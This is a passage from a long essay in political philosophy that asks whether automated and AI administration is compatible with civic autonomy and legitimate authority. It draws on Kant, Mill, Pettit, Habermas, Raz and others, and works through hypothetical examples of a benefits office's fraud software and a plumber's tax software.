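Immanuel Kant moved self-legislation from the assembly to each person's will. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he calls the will autonomous when it gives itself the law it follows, rather than taking that law from a desire, a fear or someone's command. The principle must be one that could serve as a law for everyone, so autonomy doesn't mean doing as one likes. Someone tempted to make a false promise, for example, must ask whether he could will that everyone did so. Each person is both author and subject of the moral law, much as Aristotle's citizen both rules and obeys, but holds both roles at once rather than in turn.

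Kant's *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) describes people who could think for themselves but do not. He calls their condition "minority", like that of a child with a guardian, and blames it on laziness and cowardice when they have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it. He says it is comfortable to have a book that understands for them, an adviser who acts as their conscience and a doctor who chooses their diet. Guardians then warn them that walking alone is dangerous, though they would learn to do it after a few falls. An AI assistant can be the book, the adviser and the doctor at once. Kant would object to users who have stopped thinking, since people can read books and consult doctors and still make up their own minds.

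Kant thought that a public could enlighten itself if its members were free to make "public use" of their reason, by which he meant writing for the reading public. Someone who holds a post may have to obey while on duty. An official at the benefits office might have to follow an automated system's instructions at her desk, but she should be free to publish what she thinks is wrong with them. Citizens must pay their taxes but may argue in print that the taxes are unjust. Citizens cannot criticise an automated system in any detail if the agency keeps it secret.

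Kant tests a law by asking whether a people could impose it on itself. In his example, a church assembly's oath to keep the same creed forever fails, because one generation may not prevent the next from correcting its mistakes. No parliament or peace treaty could make such an oath valid. A temporary arrangement can pass if people remain free to criticise it. By this reasoning, a people could try out automated administration for some years but could not commit its descendants to it.

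Kant's test is hypothetical, though, since a law passes if the people could have agreed to it. Kant applied the test to a monarchy and praised Frederick II of Prussia, who let his subjects argue as much as they liked as long as they obeyed. A reasonable law written by a machine and imposed by a king might pass. Kant therefore protects a people's freedom to think and criticise much better than its share in power.

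### Private life and gentle guardians

Few people have time for the citizen assemblies Rousseau called for. In his 1819 lecture *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, the Swiss-born French politician Benjamin Constant explained why they can still be free. The subject was still sensitive because the ancient idea of liberty had inspired Rousseau and much of the ideology of the French Revolution, as Levy (2019) explains in *Two Hundred Years of the Liberty of the Moderns*.

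Constant used "ancient liberty" to mean taking part directly in public decisions, such as voting on laws and judging officials in the public square. The citizens who had it had almost no independence in private life. In Sparta, for example, a musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. He used "modern liberty" to mean being free to choose one's work and religion, use one's property, speak one's mind and have some influence on the government. Constant thought ancient liberty was no longer possible because modern states are so large that no citizen notices the effect of his own vote. Modern citizens are also busy with commerce and have no slaves to do the work while they debate.

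Modern citizens therefore appoint representatives, as rich people hire stewards. Sensible employers watch their stewards, learn enough about their own affairs to judge the work, and dismiss those who do it badly. Constant feared that modern citizens would be less careful, and might become so absorbed in private life that they gave up their share of power. The authorities would be glad to spare them every trouble "except those of obeying and paying". He compared giving up this share to not caring that a house is built on sand because one lives on the first floor.

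Constant's argument allows a people to hand much of its administration over to software, and even supports doing so, since he valued the time that representation left for private interests. But citizens would have to watch the software, understand enough to judge it, and keep the power to dismiss it at intervals that are not too long. Someone who lets software manage her savings needs to do much the same, but unlike a citizen, she can act without others' agreement.

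Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who had travelled in the United States, feared in *Democracy in America* that democracies would develop a new and gentle kind of despotism, which elections might not prevent. He imagined an immense power that looks after people's security, pleasures and business and covers society with small, complicated, uniform rules. It resembles a parent, except that it keeps people in permanent childhood. It seldom forces anyone to act, but it constantly restrains people until they lose the will to act for themselves. Such a power could coexist with elections because citizens would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then return to it, consoled that they had picked their own guardians.

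Tocqueville also argues that freedom may be more necessary in small matters than in great ones. Great acts of obedience are rare, while subjection in small things happens every day and gradually wears people down. Eventually they can no longer choose their rulers well, because they have lost the habit of governing anything. He would prefer a benefits system that the people had voted for to one that nobody had, but he would not think the vote settled the matter, because a citizen might vote on the system once in several years and deal with its rules every month.

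This is a prediction about character, and Tocqueville supports it with little more than his impressions of centralised states. It looks wrong about much everyday automation, since nobody becomes submissive by letting a filter sort the mail. It is more plausible when people cannot challenge a decision, or can do so only with great effort, like the parents who faced HMRC's long questionnaire. Tocqueville's remedies suit such cases. He recommends elected local bodies, associations strong enough to resist the government, a free press, and courts that must hear even the humblest person's smallest complaint.

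### Mill's good despot

Mill's argument does not depend on the government doing anything wrong. Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), attacks the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if only people could be sure of a good despot. He thought good despots extremely rare, but for the sake of argument he grants the despot good laws, fair courts, able officials and light taxes. This is a large concession, he points out. The despot would have to be "all-seeing" and supervise every branch of government in every district, with only 24 hours in the day. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

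1. Suppose that a despot administers the country perfectly.
2. Under any despot, the people have no voice in their common affairs.
3. People develop their intelligence and their concern for others by using them, and very few will think hard about something if their thinking can have no practical effect.
4. So the people will lose the ability to think about public affairs and the habit of caring about them, or never acquire either.
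5. The most important part of good government is the improvement of the people themselves.
6. Therefore, even a perfect despotism is not the best form of government.

Mill had defended the third premise two years earlier, in the third chapter of *On Liberty*. He says there that people exercise perception, judgement and moral preference only in making choices, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles and try cases. He says it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the men and women of his own day for them, because what people are like matters to him as well as what gets done.

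Mill thought that someone who has nothing to do for his country will not care about it. He argued that a good despotism could therefore be worse than a bad one in an advanced country, because it saps people's energy. In his view, Augustus's mild rule left the Romans too weak to resist Tiberius. In the chapter *That the Ideally Best Form of Government is Representative Government*, Mill concluded that even the smallest public function is useful to the person who takes part in it. He reasoned that the ideal government must be representative, since most people in a large country can take part only in minor public business.

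### An accurate machine in the despot's place

If a machine governed in place of the despot, the first premise would be easier to believe, since a machine can attend to every district at once. But perfect administration requires more than accuracy, because Mill's despot makes good laws as well as applying them. The invented benefits office decides 99% of claims correctly under the legal rules on who is entitled to payment, but that figure doesn't measure whether the rules are good. By granting perfection, Mill also set aside his other main argument for self-government, that people's interests are safe only when they can defend them. That argument applies in full to any real system, including an office that wrongly stops 100 payments a month.

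Whether the second premise still holds depends on what the machine does. If it only applies rules made by citizens or their representatives, and the citizens can replace it, they have a voice and nobody is a despot. Mill was willing to leave skilled work to experts. Later in the same book he proposes a small commission to draft legislation, with no power to enact it, because he thought a large assembly bad at drafting. If the machine makes the rules and nobody can replace it, the second premise holds as fully as it does for a king.

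The third premise is a psychological claim with little evidence behind it. The studies of students and financial professionals who relied on software concern particular tasks and do not show what happens to citizens. The premise also matters less for some kinds of automation than for others. Most citizens have never checked a benefit claim, so if software replaces the clerks who do, the public loses very little practice in governing. It would lose more if software replaced juries, school boards or local councils, where ordinary people make the decisions. Mill valued jury service and parish offices because they gave people this practice.

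A defender of automated administration can reply that people freed from administration would use their powers elsewhere, perhaps in science, business, music or bringing up children, all of which take judgement. Constant's busy modern citizen largely lives this way. Mill partly anticipated this reply. He admits that under a despot private business would still require some intelligence and a few scholars would pursue science, but he thinks most people's ideas and sympathies would become narrow. This seems too pessimistic, because by his own account people think hard when they expect to use the results, and an engineer or a parent can expect that every day.

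The reply is weaker for the ability to govern. A nation of excellent engineers and musicians may have no idea whether its benefits system is fair, or how to organise to change it. People need the ability to govern to decide whether to keep the machine, so if they lost it they would also lose control over the machine. Tocqueville's associations might preserve some of this ability, since people who run a trade union or a sports club have to argue, vote and compromise. People could also spend the time they saved on politics and debate the rules while software applied them, though on Mill's view most would bother only if the debate could change the rules.

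Not everyone will accept the fifth premise. A family waiting for its money may reasonably care more about prompt payment than about the improvement of the people. Mill's emphasis on improvement also led him to defend despotism in *On Liberty* for peoples he called barbarians, so long as it improved them. A machine that educated citizens better than self-government did would therefore seem to pass his test. Mill accepted that a despot may well educate his people, but he argued that any education that makes them more than machines will lead them to demand control of their own lives. If he is right, such a machine could rule legitimately only until it had educated them.

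Mill also has an argument that doesn't depend on this psychology. He imagines a despot who permits a free press, local self-government and elected councils but keeps the final power. Sooner or later, public opinion will oppose him. If he gives way, he becomes a constitutional king. Otherwise, he must suppress the opposition or face a lasting conflict that he will eventually lose. Even before then, he can take back the people's liberties, so Mill calls the people "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". The same is true if the final power belongs to a machine or to the people who control one. Even if the rules were excellent and citizens were active, well informed and content, they would have no way to overrule that power.

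## Modern accounts of civic autonomy

Constant thought that private liberty and a share in government compete for a busy citizen's time, while Rousseau asked each person to hand all his rights to the community. Philosophers since the 1990s have looked for an account of self-government that requires neither trading private liberty against participation nor surrendering one's rights. Jürgen Habermas thinks that citizens govern themselves when they can see themselves as authors of the law. Philip Pettit thinks that what matters is that nobody has uncontrolled power over them. Relational egalitarians think that nobody should rank above anybody else.

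### Authors of the law

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas, a German philosopher, distinguished private autonomy from public autonomy. Private autonomy is the freedom that legal rights give people to pursue their own aims without answering to anyone. Citizens exercise public autonomy when they make law together. He argued that each presupposes the other:

1. Citizens can govern themselves through law only if the law already treats them as persons with rights.
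2. They also need those rights in order to take part freely, since someone who could lose her home for speaking up will hardly speak up.
3. Equal rights need content, though, and no theorist can work out in advance which differences between people the law should take into account.
4. Only the people who will live with the rights can settle that, by arguing and legislating together.
5. So private autonomy depends on public autonomy, and public autonomy on private.

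Habermas illustrated the third and fourth steps with laws meant to help working women. Legislators gave women special protection, for example during pregnancy, and some of these rules made employers less willing to hire women. He thought women themselves had to take part in deciding where their situation differed from men's and whether the difference mattered, and that more benevolence would not have solved the problem.

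Habermas holds that law is legitimate only if the people it binds can also see themselves as its authors, though not all of them need to have wanted it. His test is whether everyone affected could agree to the law in a rational discussion, settled by argument rather than threats. Kant's test was similar, but a ruler could apply it alone. Habermas required real discussion in the press, in associations and in parliament, because nobody can tell by private reflection what other people would accept. An outvoted citizen is still a co-author if she can reopen the argument after the vote.

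Habermas thought officials could choose how to carry out a law but not rewrite its purposes. Where a law leaves them to weigh one value against another, he wanted the people affected to take part in the weighing. Using fraud software involves a lot of such weighing. In a hypothetical benefits office, the software wrongly stops one payment for every four it rightly stops. A stricter or looser setting would change that ratio, and facts about the claimants can't determine which ratio is right.

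Co-authorship is easy to satisfy formally. Benefit claimants often have little time or money for politics, so a law can result from an open public debate in which hardly any of them spoke. A rule is also hard to debate again if nobody outside the agency can state it.

### Freedom without a master

Mill's good despot leaves his people alone but can interfere whenever he likes. Pettit, an Irish philosopher, has built a theory of freedom on cases of this kind. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* reaches it through two rival theories. Hobbes thought that people are unfree only when something blocks what they want to do. The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin required every option to be open, like a row of doors, including those a person does not want. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper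 who could shut a door at will, because anyone who walked through would then do so by permission.

Pettit defines domination as another agent's power to interfere in someone's choices at will, whether or not the agent uses it. The standard example is a slave with a kindly master, who lets him marry, trade and travel as he likes and never gives an order. In Berlin's metaphor, all the doors are open to the slave, but he still depends on the master's goodwill and has reason to keep him in a good mood. For a modern case, Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, imagines an employer who could dismiss workers for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time.

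Interference does not dominate a person who controls it. In another of Pettit's examples, a drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over at once, he interferes, but on the drinker's terms. The gambler who told his bank to block payments to bookmakers is in a similar position. Pettit extends the idea to the state. Taxes and laws interfere with everyone, but they do not dominate citizens who together control what the state does, provided that this control also protects each of them individually, since a majority can dominate too.

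Nobody can be safe from every possible interference, so Pettit sets a standard for how much protection is enough. People's basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving home and managing their own affairs, are protected well enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, whatever they actually feel. A shy person who avoids eye contact can therefore meet the standard, while a slave does not meet it even if he is brave enough to stare down his master. A benefits claimant meets it if she can disagree with a caseworker without good reason to worry about her payments.

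### Nobody above anybody

Slaves also rank below their masters, and some philosophers think this is the main objection to slavery. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) traces much of political thought, including the case for democracy, to claims against inferiority. He thinks only a natural person can be someone's superior, so an official can outrank a citizen but a state or a company cannot.

According to Kolodny, officials do not rank above citizens if they use their power only for impersonal reasons, live under their own decisions, answer to the public, and give every citizen an equal opportunity to influence them. A citizen cannot say that someone else rules her if nobody had more influence over the decision than she did. Kolodny's formal version of equal influence requires only that two voters be equally likely to cast the deciding vote if every pattern of other votes were equally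 likely. He admits that this assumption is unrealistic, and that a society with a permanent minority or rigged electoral boundaries could meet the requirement.

Pettit objects that Kolodny makes too weak a case for law. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Kolodny thinks that power subordinates someone only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits. On that view, a Torvald who regretted his power and never used it would solve Nora's problem, even though she would still depend on his staying that way.

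The American philosopher Thomas Christiano defends an equal say in lawmaking as a way of showing people respect. According to Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), Christiano argues that people disagree about justice and misjudge one another's interests, so even a fair law can look like contempt to some of those it affects. Giving everyone's judgement equal weight in making the law, he argues, shows respect in a way that all of them can see.

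Viehoff, a political philosopher, doubts that an equal say amounts to ruling oneself. A voter bound by the majority's decisions gains a tiny share of control over millions of other lives and loses a large share of control over the same part of her own. He thinks an equal say instead gives her what he calls nonsubjection, which means that nobody has more control over her relationship with other citizens than she has. He compares citizens to a married couple. Two spouses may care for each other equally and have the same rights, but they are not equals if the richer one can settle every important question and the poorer one could not have an equal say even when it mattered to her.

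Viehoff therefore concludes that people can preserve their equality by submitting disputes to an impartial outsider or by tossing a coin, since neither gives any of them more control than the others. Rousseau would have rejected this conclusion. People who settle disputes in these ways lose collective autonomy, which Viehoff also values, but none of them is subject to another.

### Three ways to run the benefits office

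The benefits office example shows where these accounts disagree. In all three versions, software stops 500 of 10,000 claims a month, 100 of them wrongly. In the first, parliament has debated the system and voted for it. In the second, ministers of an elected government introduce it by order and can change it by order. In the third, a company owns the software and decides how strict it is, and the office sees only the results.

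| | Approved by vote | Imposed by ministers | Run by a private supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas: can claimants see themselves as authors? | Yes, if they could take part in the debate and can reopen it | Only if the system carries out purposes that the law has already settled | No, while the company settles questions of value in private |
| Pettit: does anyone have uncontrolled power over them? | Not if each claimant can also challenge a decision | Yes, unless parliament or the courts can stop the ministers | Yes, however well the company behaves |
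| Kolodny: does anyone rank above them? | No, if everyone had an equal say | Perhaps not, if the ministers are accountable and live under the same rules | Yes, if its managers answer to nobody |

If claimants are a permanent minority and lose every vote on how strict the system should be, Kolodny's formal requirement is still met. Pettit would object that the majority can do as it likes with them, and would want each claimant to have some means of challenge. Habermas would ask whether the majority had to answer the claimants' arguments in the debate. Viehoff would ask about the voters' motives, because he thinks majority decisions lose their special authority when people vote only for their own benefit.

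The accounts divide differently over scrupulous ministers who follow impersonal reasons, let the system check their own relatives' claims and answer every question about it. Pettit suspects that officials could meet Kolodny's conditions by choice. If he is right, Kolodny's account implies that these ministers would stop being anyone's superiors simply by behaving well. On Pettit's own theory, they remain masters, however kind, until someone can force them to behave well. Habermas would ask whether their order fills in a judgement that parliament had left open. HMRC's 12-week rule did something like this.

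The supplier's managers could make the software stricter tomorrow, and no claimant could stop them. A contract might fix much of this problem if the office controlled the settings, could inspect the software and could end the arrangement quickly. The company would then be more like the friend with the key. If the supplier were a strictly impartial body with nothing to gain from any outcome, Viehoff could say that citizens were still equals among themselves. Habermas and Pettit would both say that citizens no longer governed themselves, because the supplier would rule them, even if it did so fairly.

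### Software in place of officials

A machine might seem better than an impartial outsider because it is not a person. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that anyone who worries about domination or inferiority has strong reasons to welcome automated administration. They start from the rule of law, under which published laws restrain officials. But somebody has to decide whether a case falls under a law, and a vague law leaves that person with discretion. Police in the United States, for example, may search people on "reasonable suspicion", and the authorities often defer to the officer's judgement of what is suspicious. A person searched this way is at the mercy of the officer's will, even if the officer means well.

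Pettit accepts official discretion under certain conditions, including that people can challenge decisions and have good reason to trust the officials who make them. He might add that no state can do without discretion. Sparks and Jayaram reply that software now offers an alternative, because a program has no will for anyone to depend on. They argue that it applies the same rule to each case, so people can plan around it, and that its output does not vary with mood or a claimant's politeness.

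They make a similar argument from equality. Kolodny has written favourably of inherited laws because the dead cannot be anyone's superiors. On their view, a machine cannot be a superior either, so a claimant is not beneath the software that refuses her.

Claimants have reason to be deferential when clerks have wide discretion, and one may suspect that a neighbour did better because the clerk liked her accent. Software that applies a published rule removes that reason. But in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, a study of the systems that connect people online, Lazar (2024) stresses that such systems let those who design and deploy them exercise power over everyone else. In a benefits office, power likewise moves from clerks whom claimants could meet to someone they will probably never hear of, who sets the system's strictness and so decides whether it stops, say, 500 claims or 800.

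Sparks and Jayaram anticipate this objection. They answer that even if software transmits its makers' will, people are better off under a general decision made in advance than under an official's decision in each case. They concede that this is not enough, because a bank's lending algorithm that customers can neither influence nor challenge encodes the bankers' interests. They argue that automated government reduces domination if the people's representatives adopt the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it relies only on factors that everyone could accept, a form of what philosophers call public reason.

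These conditions are nearly the same as those Pettit sets for human officials. The benefits office that parliament voted for meets them better than the supplier's version does. Most of the protection comes from citizens' control of the system. The machine's lack of a will only removes discretion from individual cases, but that is still valuable, particularly for people whom officials tend to treat badly.

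The first answer also assumes that the rules do not change. Laws usually change slowly, because people must learn of a new law before they can comply with it, but software can change overnight. Lazar points out that one person can alter a system through which billions of people deal with one another, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he decided to change Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts. A minister or supplier who can quietly change the settings has something close to a clerk's discretion over 10,000 claims at once. The comparison with inherited laws also fails, because dead lawmakers cannot change the laws they made. Claimants also cannot plan around a rule they are not allowed to see, and Sparks and Jayaram themselves say the gain in predictability depends on transparency.

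Automated rule can also go wrong when nobody intends it to. Suppose no official had noticed that Australia was unlawfully cancelling job seekers' payments. Pettit thinks an agent must be aware of a power in order to have it, so on his theory nobody would have dominated the job seekers. But they would still have lost their income under a rule their own representatives had replaced. Habermas's account explains this wrong better, because citizens could no longer claim to have authored the rule. Pettit could still direct a complaint to the state, since he thinks people may be owed a remedy even when nobody is to blame.

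Some philosophers in Pettit's republican tradition deny that domination needs a dominator. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, considers an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower anyone there, but only his male victims could count on the law to punish him. For Gädeke, domination lies in that difference in standing, which exists whether or not a mugger turns up. If she is right, software can help to dominate a group by lowering its members' standing, even though software has no will. DWP's advances model deserves scrutiny on this ground because it refers non-UK nationals at a higher rate.

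### AI agents and platforms

Sparks and Jayaram set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which seemed remote from their concerns in 2022. Such AI is less remote now that AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves. Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Some agents make plans, like a local council that works out how to reduce whatever dangers arise. Others only follow plans, like the lifeguards the council hires, who have a ready response for each kind of emergency. Either kind can dominate people, as the lifeguards would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

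Pettit draws this distinction for people and groups, but it fits software quite well. A system that matches claims against a fixed list of responses resembles the lifeguards. If an office told an AI agent to reduce fraud and left it to work out how, the agent would resemble the council. It might still not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, because it is unclear what would count as a machine being aware of its own power. Lazar avoids this puzzle. He says that an AI system itself exercises power when it makes decisions that materially affect people and that its designers and deployers could not foresee or control, even if it is not morally responsible for them. If he is right, a claimant could be subject to a power that no person fully directed, and so would lack the kind of freedom that Sparks and Jayaram had in mind.

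Platforms raise the older worry about the people in charge. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users, because users adjust their behaviour to systems they cannot hold to account. His example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices will not spoil the surprise. The example is weak, since Pettit does not think people need protection against trivial harms.

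Hamilton's political argument is stronger. Executives and foreign actors can use platforms to influence elections, while national regulators struggle to reach multinational companies or keep up with them. For Pettit, citizens' control of the state makes its interference acceptable, and elections are a large part of that control. If a company could steer what citizens saw before they voted, they would have less control even over a benefits system that parliament had approved.

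### Lazar's three values

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, judges power over others by three values instead of one. The first is negative liberty, which he defines as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. He does not count justified interference as a loss of liberty, so the 400 correct stops at the benefits office take none away. The 100 mistaken stops do reduce liberty, and so does the risk of a mistaken stop that every honest claimant bears.

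His second value, relational equality, requires people to recognise one another as moral equals and to live under institutions that support this. The third, collective self-determination, is a society's power to shape the terms of its common life when the structures it has inherited do not reflect its values. This is close to Habermas's public autonomy. An accurate and even-handed system could still fall short of collective self-determination if ministers imposed it.

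Lazar gives two reasons for not adopting Pettit's ideal of non-domination. He takes republicans to want to eliminate the possibility of wrongful interference. He thinks this is neither possible nor desirable, and would minimise the risk instead. He also thinks non-domination combines several concerns that explain more when kept separate.

Pettit's reply to Kolodny also answers the first reason. Pettit distinguishes a power that someone has now from the possibility that someone may acquire one. Strangers might one day band together to rob a claimant, but they do not dominate her now because no such group exists. The supplier that can stop her payment does exist, and republicans want to control powers of that kind, not rule out every conceivable one. They can add that low risk is not enough, because even if the supplier's director is reliably kind and the risk of wrongful interference from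 her is close to zero, claimants still have reason to stay on her good side. Lazar can agree that something is wrong here, since the director's position offends against equality and self-determination.

His second reason is harder to answer, because in practice some of the three values can increase without the others. If the office cut its mistaken stops from 100 a month to 10, claimants would gain a good deal of liberty but no more say. If it gave them an equal say and the public then voted to keep the system unchanged, they would gain equality and self-determination, but 100 of them a month would still lose money they were owed. Someone who asked only whether anybody dominated the claimants could easily overlook the benefit of reducing mistaken stops.

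## Authority: when a decision gives people reason to obey

Authority is the power to give directives that people have reason to follow because of their source. A benefits office that made more accurate decisions would give claimants less to complain about, but they would have reason to obey it only if it had authority. Some philosophers think nobody can have authority over a responsible adult. Others think it can come from being right more often than the people who obey, so greater accuracy could itself create authority.

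### Advice, commands and control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) defines a theoretical authority as someone whose judgement is a reason for belief, such as a doctor making a diagnosis. Similarly, a weather forecast gives people a reason to believe that it will rain, but they still decide whether to take an umbrella. A practical authority gives people reasons to act.

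Commands also differ from requests, as *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz 2003) explains. Someone who asks a friend to help carry her groceries expects him to weigh the request against his other reasons for acting. A mother who orders her son to wash the dishes means the order to replace reasons such as wanting to play tennis, not to be weighed against them. A mugger may get his way as reliably as the mother does, but only because he has power over his victim, who has no duty to hand over her wallet.

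An automated route planner gives advice, and a fraud score becomes part of a command if managers tell staff that they must follow it. But a system that stops a payment by itself does not direct the claimant to do anything, so she can neither obey nor disobey. At most, someone could demand that she not get round the stop, for example by claiming again under another name. Some theorists think that political authority in general requires only that citizens have a duty not to interfere when the state enforces its rules, not that they have a duty to obey those rules.

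Software may be unable to give commands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Enoch holds that anyone who exercises authority must intend to give another person a reason to act and intend her to recognise this. If software has no intentions, the authority can belong only to the people who use it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and lawmaking, starts from Joseph Raz's idea of a subject who issues directives and claims legitimate authority to do so. It adds that authority in law also depends on the norms of a legal system. By that standard, a language model that drafts an excellent regulation has not made law, just as Rousseau's lawgiver drafted laws but could not enact them.

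### Wolff's argument against obedience

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that an autonomous person cannot accept anyone's authority, whether or not the person giving orders knows best. Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Adults can choose how to act and can reason about their choices, so they are responsible for what they do.
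2. A responsible person has a duty to work out for herself what she ought to do. She may take advice, but only once she has judged that it is good advice. Doing this is what Wolff means by autonomy.
3. To have authority is to have a right to obedience, and to obey is to do what someone says because he says it.
4. Anyone who acts for that reason accepts another person's decision as final instead of making her own.
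5. So nobody can fulfil the duty of autonomy and also accept the authority of a state.
6. If everyone always has that duty, no state has a right to obedience.

An anarchist of this kind can still do what the law requires, so the conclusion is less disruptive than it sounds. On a sinking ship, Wolff might follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats because disobedience would cause confusion. He would do the same if everyone were following an ordinary passenger's orders, so he is not accepting that the captain has authority. An official who thought this way could follow a fraud system's output whenever she judged that doing so was best, but could not treat the output as settling the matter.

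Wolff accepts that people learn from one another, but only as mathematicians do, by following an argument and seeing that it is valid. He contrasts this with believing an explorer's account of places one cannot see. A fraud score with no explanation is like the explorer's account. A letter saying that travel records show an absence of 13 weeks is closer to an argument, since the claimant can check the dates.

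The weakest point in Wolff's argument is the claim that people must always decide for themselves. He admits that it is reasonable to put oneself in a doctor's hands, and even wonders whether it is ever reasonable not to defer in a world of technical expertise. If this duty has exceptions, he needs to explain why obeying a state cannot be one of them. His argument also implies that neither an elected parliament nor a private supplier has authority, so he needs other grounds for saying that one deserves more support than the other.

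### Raz's answer

Raz thought that authority could be a service to the people under it. His "service conception" consists of three connected theses.

According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. For example, citizens already have reason to pay a fair share of common costs, and a tax law should set how much each of them owes on that basis.

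The normal justification thesis explains how someone usually comes to have authority. Roughly, one person has authority over another if the second would probably act better on the reasons that apply to her by following the first person's directives than by relying on her own judgement. In Hershovitz's example, Andy is ill and knows nothing about medicine, so he will do better by taking the drugs that Eboo, a doctor, tells him to take. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor, and his mother has no authority over him when she prescribes folk remedies. Eboo might have authority over Dave even if Dave knew slightly more, because Dave's judgement about his own illness could be biased. A body can also have authority over drivers without knowing more than they do, because everyone needs to drive on the same side of the road and the body can settle which side.

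According to the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive replaces some of a person's other reasons for acting rather than being weighed alongside them. Once a court has given a binding judgment, for example, the parties can no longer act on their original claims. They may still think they should have won, since the thesis limits only the reasons people act on.

On Raz's theory, authority varies by person and by subject, which implies that states often claim more authority than they have. An automated system's authority would vary in the same way. If software applies tax law better than a plumber does, it could have authority over her tax return, but not over her accountant's return or over how she spends her money.

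The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways Raz can answer Wolff. He can accept the duty of autonomy and say that a person fulfils it when she decides for herself that she will do better by following someone else. Or he can deny that this duty exists, because what matters is acting on good reasons, whoever thought of them. Only the first answer requires the person to understand why she should follow, so it fits better with the idea that people can delegate decisions and still govern themselves.

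Raz adds an independence condition, because in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. The encyclopedia gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose, though it may still be better for him to choose his own friends.

### An example: 95 right, then 83

A hypothetical example shows why Raz wanted directives to replace people's reasons instead of adding to them. A self-employed plumber uses tax software to sort 100 purchases into those she can deduct from her taxable income and those she cannot. The software gets 95 right. She disagrees with it about 20 and changes those answers, but the software was right about 16 of them and she was right about four. Her changes reduce the number of correct answers from 95 to 83 (95 − 16 + 4).

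The plumber caught four of the software's five mistakes, but she also changed 16 correct answers. With two possible answers, overriding the software increases the number of correct answers only if she is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree, and she was right in a fifth. She gave the software's answer some weight, since she kept it whenever she had no strong view of her own, but she would have got more answers right by letting it replace her judgement.

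Critics object that it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case when they support a different decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz's main response is that people should look out for clear exceptions and otherwise follow the rule. Suppose that two of the software's five errors were obvious, such as deducting a birthday cake as pipe fittings. If the plumber had corrected only those, she would have got 97 right, more than by following the software every time or by reconsidering every case. This works only if she can spot an absurd answer without checking all the others in detail.

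The figures depend on who decides which answers count as right. The software's maker might count an answer as correct if tax inspectors had accepted similar ones in the past. But if inspectors often refused some deductions that the law allows, and few people appealed, the plumber could have been legally right about several of the 16. By Raz's dependence thesis, the software's answers should be based on the reasons that apply to her, which come from tax law and not from the inspectors' habits. Similarly, a system could apply HMRC's 12-week rule perfectly and still be wrong about who was ordinarily resident.

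The plumber also cannot know the rates. She will probably hear about a mistake only if an inspector examines her return, and an advertised 95% could be an average across trades, with a much lower figure for plumbers. Raz's test depends on whether she would in fact do better by following the software, so the software could have authority over her without her being able to tell, or she could follow bad software in good faith. In practice, she needs results for cases like hers from someone who does not profit from selling the software.

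Finally, the example involves a task that few people want to do themselves. Suppose the software had picked her friends instead, with the same success rates. Under the independence condition, it might then be better for her to choose for herself and make 83 good choices than to let the software make 95. The condition does not specify which decisions people should make for themselves or how much worse a result they should accept to do so, and people will disagree about both. Someone who agrees with Mill that people develop their judgement by using it will probably apply the condition to more decisions than someone who thinks mainly of results.

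### Being right and having a right to command

The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks that Raz has explained something other than authority. He describes a client who would earn more by following her financial adviser's instructions than by making her own choices. She may be foolish to ignore the adviser, but he has no standing to demand that she obey, and she is not accountable to him if she refuses. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, says that the prospect of doing better may justify treating the adviser as an authority but is the wrong kind of reason to establish that he is one.

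Raz replies that a person can have a duty to follow someone's directives even if the person giving them has no right to be obeyed. In his view, a duty is a reason that applies to people whatever they want and that replaces competing reasons. He can add that clients are free not to pursue wealth, so the adviser is only making recommendations for people who do, or that people may prefer to make investment decisions for themselves. These replies work fairly well for the adviser, and also for the plumber, who owes the software company nothing if she ignores its answers.

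Christiano gives a harder case. George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run one of their weapons factories because he knows he would be worse at it than any other candidate. He will slow production most by following their instructions, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him. The philosopher Nathan Adams would rule this out by also requiring whoever gives directives to be trustworthy enough and to accept the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have reason to do. By that standard, a supplier that disclaimed all responsibility for its fraud system's mistakes would lack authority, however accurate the system was.

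The democratic objection to Raz's test concerns rules that bind everybody. Hershovitz argues that the test is inadequate for democratic governments, and Rondel's *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012) argues that sound outcomes cannot fully explain why citizens should obey democratic decisions. For Christiano and many other democratic theorists, an equal vote respects everyone's judgement. Someone who breaks the resulting law because she thinks she knows better claims a right to settle the matter for everyone. Her duty to obey therefore depends on how the people reached the decision, and holds even if she does know better. By the same reasoning, a machine that could write a better tax law than parliament would have no right to impose it.

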